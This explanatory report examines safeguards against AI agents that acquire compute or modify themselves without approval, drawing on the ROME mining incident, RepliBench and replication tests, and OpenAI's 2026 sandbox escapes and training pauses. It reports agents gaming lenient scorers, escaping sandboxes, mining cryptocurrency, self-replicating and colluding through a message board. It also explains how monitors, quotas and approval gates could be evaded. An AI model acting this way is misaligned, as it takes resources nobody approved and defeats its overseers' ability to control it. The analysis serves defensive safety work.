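The research agent in *Infinity Machine* combines several safeguards against these problems. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, an independent researcher, built it in October 2026 to work on problems whose answers a program can check. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and procedure for improving itself, together called its "genome". A separate program, the "kernel", holds the scoring programs, budget and rules, and the agent cannot write to it. Ganesan's principle is that anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs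 in the kernel.

The kernel also records what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's account, and it scores each solution in a fresh sandbox. Where a task has hidden data, the score that counts comes from problems that no agent sees. These precautions were necessary because agents that had permission to look for better solutions exploited lenient scoring programs to get higher scores instead. This happened four times, usually on the first try. For tasks with an exact check, the hidden score comes from the same program as the public one, so a mistake in that program affects both.

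By default, agents work in sandboxes without network access, where most of the file system is read-only. Unless an agent escapes its sandbox, it cannot send a copy of its work elsewhere or rent a computer. Each run also has a spending cap, normally $4, which the system checks before every call to the model. The cap can end a run at any step, so an agent that gets stuck or starts an unplanned project can waste only a little money. A cap on model calls alone would not be enough for agents that train models, because GPU time can cost more than the calls. On one of Ganesan's tasks, model calls cost $9.47 and GPU time cost about $25 or more.

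When the agent proposes a change to itself, the kernel first checks that the change affects at most 12 files and does not alter the kernel. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of which is held out so that the agent cannot tailor its change to it. The score on either set may fall by no more than 0.03, and the cost may be no more than 1.5 times that of the old version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change until a person has reviewed it.

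Suppose the current version scores 0.60 on both sets and costs $2.00 to run. The kernel would treat four possible changes as follows:

| Score on ordinary tasks | Score on held-out tasks | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.62 | $2.50 | Accepted |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | $2.00 | Rejected, because the held-out score fell by 0.05 |
| 0.66 | 0.62 | $3.20 | Rejected, because the cost rose 1.6-fold |
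| 0.95 | 0.93 | $2.00 | Held for a person to review |

Reviewing large gains uses limited human attention well, because a sudden jump may mean the agent has found a flaw in the test. But an agent could gain 0.25 and then another 0.1 without triggering a review. Small losses can also add up. If the kernel compared each version only with the previous one, ten accepted changes that each lost 0.03 would lower the score by 0.3. Comparing each version with the original as well would catch both gradual gains and gradual losses, but it would not remove the mathematical limits on approval gates.

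The gate also measures only performance and cost. An agent that solved more problems but refused far fewer harmful requests, as in the misevolution study, would pass unless the tasks included safety tests.

The kernel keeps every earlier version, so the operator can undo a bad change. This is easy when the change is a few text files. To undo what Irregular's agent did, an operator would need a saved copy of the old weights and would have to delete every copy of the new ones. Even then, any secret the new model had revealed to a user would remain exposed.

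There is little evidence on how well the gate works. The system tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected the playbook as too expensive. Ganesan acknowledges that manual changes were decisive for several of the research results.

Ganesan also built an autonomous mode, which removes the usual requirement that a person approve any scoring program an agent writes. Instead, the kernel tests the program on cases with known answers, and another agent tries to fool the program. If it passes, the kernel records the approval as automatic. An agent that has never seen the scoring program checks the final result. Some agents in this mode have network access because they need to search the literature.

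Ganesan ran the autonomous mode three times, at $7.59 to $9.97 per run. Each run matched the best published result without beating it. In one run, the audit rejected a proposed task because the record it cited was out of date. In another case, an agent wrote a scoring program that gave worse results higher scores, and none of the checks caught the mistake. If the tasks used to grade self-modifications contained the same mistake, the gate would favor worse versions of the agent.

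## The ROME agent and tests of acquiring compute

While a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training a coding agent called ROME, the agent used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. No one had prompted it to do either. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper on how it built the agent, describes the incident, and Axios reported it in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. ROME has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, so it is much smaller than the largest models.

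Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

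The team concluded that the behavior had emerged from reinforcement learning, as "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools. The phrase is confusing, because instrumental behavior serves a goal and a side effect doesn't. The team identified no goal that the mining served and wrote that the tasks didn't require the behavior. Some press reports still attributed a motive to ROME. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more compute and money would help with its tasks, but the team's account doesn't support this.

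The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It collected examples of unsafe behavior and built a system that hid similar temptations in ordinary tasks. For instance, the quickest way to finish a code-editing task might be to change a protected system file. The team then produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely and used them in later training. The Particle.news digest *Alibaba-Affiliated AI Agent Attempted Crypto Mining and Opened Reverse SSH Tunnel* reports that the team also tightened the sandbox, but the team names no new sandbox rule in its own account of the incident. Better training data can make an agent less likely to misuse its access, but it doesn't restrict that access.

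### An accident of training?

A skeptic could explain the mining without supposing that ROME wanted anything. The team's starting point for reinforcement learning was a standard method that adjusts the model in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole episode of work, $R(\tau)$ is its reward and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model produces that episode. Every action in the episode gets the same credit. If an agent fixes a bug and also starts a miner, and the fix passes its tests, training makes both actions more likely. Averaged over very many episodes, an irrelevant action gains nothing. But a rare one that happens to appear in a few successful episodes can become more common by luck. The team later refined the method to give credit to shorter stretches of work, which should weaken this effect. Nobody has shown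 that this is what happened to ROME, but it would explain why the mining served no apparent purpose.

The evidence also comes from a single team, whose account of the incident doesn't give the number of episodes, the processor time lost or the money earned. The match between firewall alerts and the agent's actions makes an outside intruder unlikely. It is harder to rule out that the agent installed a software package containing a hidden miner, which could leave a similar trace. Either way, the agent used compute for something nobody had approved, and the team learned about it from firewall alerts rather than from training metrics.

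The incident was not self-improvement in the sense used here, because mining earns money but doesn't make an agent more capable. ROME may have slowed its own improvement, since the mining took processors away from its training. But money can buy compute, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much compute agents may use in a test changes the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. An agent that diverted the same processors to fine-tuning a copy of itself would have exploited the same gap in the team's controls and would have had less reason to send the outside traffic that set off the alarm.

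### RepliBench

ROME already had processors to misuse. AISI tests whether agents could obtain their own, as part of a benchmark of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench*, from spring 2025, works backward from that outcome to everything it requires and arrives at four stages:

- **Obtaining resources:** getting money or compute, for example by opening an account with a cloud provider.
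- **Obtaining weights:** copying a model's weights out of a protected system.
- **Replicating:** setting up a working copy on new machines, which may then have to do the same.
- **Persisting:** keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control.

AISI divided the stages into 20 evaluations, with 65 individual tasks by one count in its announcement and 86 by another. The agents worked in a sandbox that simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible, so most of the accounts they opened and the people they persuaded were not real. AISI tested each ability separately. An agent that fails at a necessary step probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes every step might still fail to complete them in sequence.

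The best of the seven models in the first round had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions, it reached that threshold for 9 of the 20. The threshold is generous, since an agent with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it, but it suits a security test because agents can retry.

The models were already good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity card, often because they tried to draw the card with simple graphics code. Some failures were weak evidence about ability, because the model reported finishing a task without doing anything, or noticed that its surroundings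 were simulated and refused to continue.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that, on 11 of the 20 evaluations, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at setting up copies and keeping them running. This is a concern for unauthorized self-improvement because an agent seeking more compute for its current work may need only to obtain money and compute. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute had "not yet" seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results by late October 2026.

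### Replication tests in 2026

Other groups have since tested the whole sequence. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents to break into machines on a test network and set up working copies there. The larger of two Qwen models copied its own weights in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the weakness it had to exploit, and the smaller one succeeded in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The copies could then attack more machines.

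Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. The test did not include stealing a well-protected set of weights, which is probably the hardest step for a frontier model. The agents were also following instructions, so the 81% result shows ability rather than inclination. Still, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had managed only about 5%, so the improvement in one year was very large.

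The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. This criticism is strong, because Palisade had planted the weaknesses deliberately. O'Reilly also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. That depends on how large the agent is and where it is running. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Even 100 gigabytes might not stand out inside an AI company's training cluster, where jobs routinely save and move whole models.

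Success also falls with every step an agent has to complete. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes another test in which an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and copied itself 88% of the time, with ready-made tools for the last step. Together these give

$$0.80 \times 0.53 \times 0.88 \approx 0.37$$

or about 37% for the full sequence. The weakest step limits the total, so a defender who halved the 53% would also halve the overall rate.

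Anthropic published the newest results on October 12, from tests of whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, without a data center. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. The compute involved is modest. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes 15 television boxes together running one relatively large model slowly.

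Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that copies of a small Qwen model read notes left by earlier copies, and that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Such notes are part of an agent's scaffold, so the agents were improving themselves as they replicated.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's prediction that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026, with small replicators that carry their own weights following soon after. The prediction assumes that a trend in simplified tests carries over to real devices. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with the open ones it warned about. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers, where an agent would find the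 compute to train a strong successor. A network of television boxes could run many copies of a small model but would be very poorly suited to training a large one.

### The Shanghai tests

Agents can also take too much compute through commands they have permission to use. Liu, Yu and colleagues put agents in charge of a service on a computing cluster and told them to keep it available (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026). An automatic process kept shutting down running copies of the service, including the agent itself. The correct response was to create a separate service that the process wouldn't touch. The agents had no explicit instruction to replicate, but the task practically required it.

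Of 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one new copy in some trials, but only seven ever created the separate service. Most of the others kept adding copies to the old one, where the process removed them. Eleven variants sometimes tried to expand beyond three copies. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total overuse although it completed the task only 20% of the time. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement, saw that the original was still shrinking, and set up another replacement it didn't need. It took extra compute because it misjudged whether it had finished. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

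The same report includes a small test of unprompted self-modification. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Some agents rewrote the file that holds their core instructions, and the stronger models did so more often. Agents whose original instructions put security first mostly left the file alone. When the researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models, each model resisted one to six more attacks out of 30 that used hidden malicious instructions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many security discussions on the network, so a different forum might have had the opposite effect.

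### Quotas and budgets

A quota limits how many processors or running copies an account can have at once. A hard limit of three copies would have stopped the excess copies in the Shanghai tests. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is less reliable, because in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, threatening an agent with shutdown could make it try to replicate again even though it had been told not to.

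A quota would not have stopped ROME, which used processors the team had already assigned to its training. Quotas for individual agents also don't limit how much a group can use together. If 100 agents may each use eight processors, they could coordinate to use 800 on one unapproved project. A company therefore needs a limit for the whole group as well.

Budgets limit total spending, but only if a billing system that the agent cannot edit enforces them. The spending cap in the *Infinity Machine* is a simple example. However, a budget covers only the company's money. An agent that mines cryptocurrency, persuades strangers to pay it or breaks into other people's machines can obtain compute that never appears on the company's bill. Use of the company's own processors may not appear there either, unless the company charges each team for processor time.

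### Outbound access and usage accounting

The most direct protection against what ROME did is to block outbound connections unless someone has approved the destination. Many networks mainly block connections from outside, which does little against an agent that starts the connection from within. The restriction might have caused ROME's developers little trouble, because they had already removed training tasks that depended on unreliable outside services.

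Isolation would limit other agents more. An agent that installs software or searches the literature needs some outside access, and every approved destination is a possible way out. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be closed. An agent that fine-tunes a copy of itself on the company's own cluster may not need an outside connection.

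Usage accounting, which checks each job against a register of approved runs, could catch this case, but ROME's mining took place inside an approved job. Suppose a team approves 64 processors for 10 hours, or 640 processor-hours, and an agent diverts 5% of that time to mining. The meter still shows 640 processor-hours. The only difference is that training does about 5% less work, which engineers could easily blame on a slow disk or a faulty chip.

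Accounting would have to record what the processors were doing as well as who paid for them. ROME's developers worked out what the processors had been doing afterward by matching network alerts to individual training episodes, which was possible because they had kept detailed logs of the agent's actions. If several agents share one login, a company may be able to trace a job to the login but not to the agent that started it.

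### Identity checks by cloud providers

If an agent tries to rent compute elsewhere, the cloud provider can ask who the customer is, a check that banks call "know your customer". This was one of the few barriers that stopped every model in RepliBench's first round, but AISI expected it to weaken soon because image generators had improved since the tests. A provider that asks only for an email address and a phone number offers even less protection.

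An agent can also avoid the check by using a stolen account, getting a person to sign up, or running on hacked household devices, which have no sign-up process. The LessWrong post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that could copy only their scaffold and pay for access to a commercial model. Such an agent needs very little compute of its own, so the company selling access to the model would have to do the checking.

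A coding agent with access to its company's cloud account has the easiest route to more compute, because the provider has already verified the company. The provider knows which company is paying but not whether anyone there approved the order. It could ask a named person at the company to confirm any unusually large purchase. An agent could still avoid this check by placing many small orders, unless the provider tracked their total.

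## OpenAI's training pauses and access controls in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests left their test environment, entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster without authorization. The tests should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), written with the safety organization Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

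OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case. OpenAI was testing a model built to work alone for very long periods. The test task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest instructs entrants to submit their work on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model got around its sandbox's restrictions and published its result there.

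Neither case was an attempt at self-improvement. The July agents were trying to pass their tests, largely by looking for answers online. The contest model had improved a training method, but OpenAI had given it that task, and only the publication was unauthorized.

The access the agents gained in the July incident still matters, because an agent could use the same kind of access to train a successor. An administrator of a training cluster can usually start jobs, read stored passwords and alter logs. OpenAI says the cluster in the incident supported its virtual machines, so the agents did not necessarily reach any model weights or training jobs. They did reach cloud secrets, which are keys to other services. They also pooled work and computing power from separate tests, which made them far more capable together than any one agent alone, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and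 the road ahead* (2026). Some stopped their own tasks to collect credentials and access for the group.

The contest entry had a lasting effect on how other people train models. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

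### Isolation and standing privileges

In August, OpenAI set out most of its new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first is workload isolation. Code written by a model, and any software that a model's output could compromise, must now run in a stronger sandbox.

How well a sandbox prevents unapproved training runs depends on what is inside it. An agent repairing a data pipeline doesn't need GPUs or a connection to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to a cluster's machines. Without them, it could not fine-tune a copy of itself to finish the repair sooner. But an agent that trains models needs GPUs, and it could use some of them for a second, smaller run. Alibaba's ROME similarly mined cryptocurrency inside an approved job.

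Network isolation limits how far an agent can get after it breaks out of its environment. OpenAI designed the new controls so that a single compromised workload or service does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models with no live internet access. Agents that need to practice browsing use a stored copy of the web.

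An isolated agent can't rent outside processors, download another model to build on, or send a finished successor elsewhere. If the barriers between internal networks hold, it also can't move from a test machine to a training cluster. But network isolation doesn't prevent an unapproved run on the cluster where the agent already works, which is the easiest kind to start.

OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. If a coding agent launches tests for two hours a week, a permanent login still works for all 168 hours. A temporary login could expire after the two hours, cutting the time it could be misused 84-fold. If the login also specified the job and the number of chips, an unapproved run would fail even during those two hours.

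This control is probably the best suited of OpenAI's controls to preventing unapproved training, because it can tie permission to a particular approval. OpenAI has not said to what extent it does this. The weak point is the system that issues the logins, since an agent that became its administrator could grant itself any permission. OpenAI's first repair in July was only a partial fix. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the agents regained internet access within days.

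### Access to weights, and one quarantined model

OpenAI says it is adding further controls on access to model weights but gives few details. An agent needs read access to a model's weights to fine-tune a copy, and write access to change the model in service. A company can block both and still let the agent query the model. Irregular's agent was able to retrain and replace its own model because it had both kinds of access.

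Even without access to the weight files, an agent could train a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers, because this requires only ordinary use of the stronger model. Tighter controls on weights would therefore prevent direct copying and self-modification much more reliably than they would prevent an agent from creating a successor by other means.

OpenAI also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, its name for the model behind most of the July activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. If the quarantine holds, nobody can run the model, fine-tune it or build a successor from it.

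A quarantine cannot prevent the first unapproved run, but it can keep a bad result from spreading. However, it may miss related models. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the training environment became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that training had reinforced them. Any other model built from that run could behave the same way. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, also reproduced one of the July exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

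### Monitoring at a fifth of the compute

OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored agents. Monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total compute, which also includes training.

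OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This is a good default because the agent's work stops when people are unsure.

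If both limits held, an unapproved run on 512 chips would continue for about an hour after the system detected it and use 512 chip-hours, compared with 12,288 for a full day. The actual response in September was slower. An agent in a training run had reached the internet, and the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In that time, a run on 512 chips would have used 1,280 chip-hours and could easily have finished a small edit to a model's weights.

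The monitors might not flag an unapproved training run. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent that has not been told not to fine-tune a copy of itself, and does so with a valid login, does not obviously do any of these. The investigators would need a list of approved runs to compare its actions with.

Copying a dataset, editing a settings file and launching a job can each look harmless, so it helps to look at the whole sequence. After the contest incident, OpenAI built a monitor that does this and can pause a session and alert the user. In a replay of earlier misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But in one missed case, a model explored other machines "without a good reason" and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged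 to other employees. That miss is worrying because an agent looking for spare compute might behave the same way.

In July, OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning covered many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they were not running on the tests in question. The company later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* is harsher, arguing that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applied to production traffic would have been enough. OpenAI largely concedes this. Its estimate of a day's warning may be too generous, however, because it had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior.

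In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. This was a separate failure among the staff that more monitoring would not have fixed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A restart rule helps guard against unauthorized self-improvement because a person with authority must look at a suspicious run before it continues.

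OpenAI's monitoring coverage is now much wider. In August, the company required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools and use models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, it monitored every internal deployment that used tools.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that external testers METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched them in its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes. In December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

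### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026, and the scope varied a great deal.

| When | What OpenAI paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Internal use of the long-running model from the contest | Limited access returned under monitoring |
| July 20 | The service that runs isolated environments for training | Returned with significant restrictions |
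| July and August | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Resumed after two weeks |
| August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Still on hold in late August |
| From August 7 | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Resumed in stages as teams moved it to more secure systems |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Resumed on October 1 |

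Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the two-week RL pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The pause didn't stop all research. Some work resumed under the new controls, and most of the RL compute used on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements.

The hold on the largest run was more demanding because it had no fixed length. OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The August 7 restrictions were instead a response to Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development of the model until it had the right safeguards.

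The September pause followed an incident on September 20 involving an agent in training on a search task that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found a way to reach a public chatbot and asked it for help. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe because the model could not reach the live internet and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the model could reach the live internet. Monitoring did produce an alert, but people were slow to act on it.

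OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training reward had correctly penalized the behavior. On the day OpenAI announced the wider pause, it disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that these cases did not appear to have exposed nonpublic information, and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

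Training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from September 20, the date of the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25, so its other frontier work may have stopped for only about six days. OpenAI's October statement on the restart, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), covers frontier RL training in general. It doesn't mention the largest run, so it is unclear whether that run has begun.

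### A bandage or a cure

Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organization Nightingale, doubted that a pause would be enough. In Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), von Arx asked whether OpenAI would patch the problem and resume as soon as possible, or find and fix the root cause.

Besides closing the gap, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environment before restarting. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, reserved compute for continuous testing, and made such tests part of the safety cases for frontier training. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said the agents had found no way online that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding it from the monitors. This doesn't rule out ways that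 are harder to exploit. The result also depends on the agents doing their best during testing, and OpenAI's monitors can't always detect when a model is holding back.

These measures improve containment, but Von Arx also asked why models look for a way out. The July evidence suggests they do so partly because they get stuck on hard tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agent in September also turned to the network after its searches had failed. Agents that rarely give up will try riskier methods when the permitted ones run out, so an agent stuck on a hard research task could start an unapproved fine-tuning run.

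OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop, but has not yet shown how well this works. A simpler measure is to run models with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. In a test built after the incident, this could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. An agent with permission to rewrite those instructions or that software could lose this benefit.

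### Other models took up the compute

When OpenAI paused work on Astra, it shifted GPUs to other models. The company reported in September that in the week after August 7, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the RL workloads it analyzed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

The percentages make sense together only if the other models had much more compute to begin with. If $A$ is the Astra-class allocation before the restrictions and $B$ is the allocation to everything else, then

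$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models therefore had roughly a quarter of the total. For every 100 GPUs in use before the restrictions, the change looked approximately like this:

| | Before August 7 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra-class models lost about 15 GPUs and other models gained about 13, so the total barely changed. OpenAI attributes this to researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models the new rules did not cover, and it has anecdotal reports of this.

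The data cover only one week and only reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence of what a long pause would do. The Astra-class allocation had already fallen after July 20, and much of what remained was for testing the new safeguards. Some of the later decline could be due to those tests finishing.

The restrictions were still worthwhile for their purpose, which was to keep a model with possibly critical hacking abilities out of insufficiently secure environments. Other models' use of the GPUs did not undermine that purpose, but it would have made the restrictions a weak way to slow AI research. Similarly, if a company only bars agents from training its strongest model, an agent could run an unapproved experiment on a weaker one, and the cluster would look as busy as ever. A limit on total compute, or a rule requiring approval for every run on any model, would be harder to avoid.

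### Standard protections for weights

The usual protections for model weights predate these incidents and mostly address theft by people. One is two-person approval, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes for access to unreleased weights. An agent trying to fine-tune a copy of those weights would need two people to approve its access first. This would restrain an agent with a valid login better than a sandbox would, provided the approval system runs somewhere the agent can't control. An agent with administrator access to that system might be able to enter both approvals itself.

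Companies also limit outgoing data. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists such limits among its basic defenses, along with access controls, monitoring and programs to detect malicious insiders. They work well against the theft of whole models because weight files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, copying it would take

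$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice. But a change to a model can be tiny. The edit that GPT-6 Astra made to a small Qwen model altered 131,072 weights. At two bytes for each new value and four for its position, the whole edit would pass through the same connection in less than a second, and anyone who already had the original model could apply it. An unapproved run whose result stays on the company's cluster wouldn't encounter the cap at all.

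Separation of duties means that no single account can carry out a sensitive process alone. For a training run, one account might write the code, another approve the job and a third deploy the new model. The coding agent could still prepare an unapproved run, but it could not start the run or replace its own model without involving someone else.

That protection largely disappears if agents fill all the roles and accept one another's word. During the July attack, one agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued. Some other agents that found the message board refused to take part. OpenAI is building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Until there is good evidence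 that this works, at least one of the accounts that can approve a training run should belong to a person, and no agent should be able to use it.

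## Laws and government proposals on automated AI research

California, New York and the European Union have rules for frontier AI, but none requires a person to approve a training run before an agent starts it. The rules mostly require developers to write and follow safety policies and to report serious incidents. If a coding agent fine-tuned a copy of itself without approval and the run harmed nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it in California or New York, but might have to in the European Union.

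| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered | Covered, but the main report is due only when a model goes on the market |
| Loss of control | Covered if it could cause a catastrophe | Same as California | Covered, including through self-improvement |
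| Automated AI research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed as a source of risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

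### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders, and how they manage the risk that a model will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

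The law covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" only as a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a frontier agent retrained and replaced its own model during a repair job, as Irregular's much smaller agent did, that alone would not trigger a report. Deception can count without injury, but only if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that started a training job under a misleading name might meet this test, but one that openly started a job nobody had prohibited would not.

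Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face.

For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law is more useful in making a developer liable for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary policy enforceable. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

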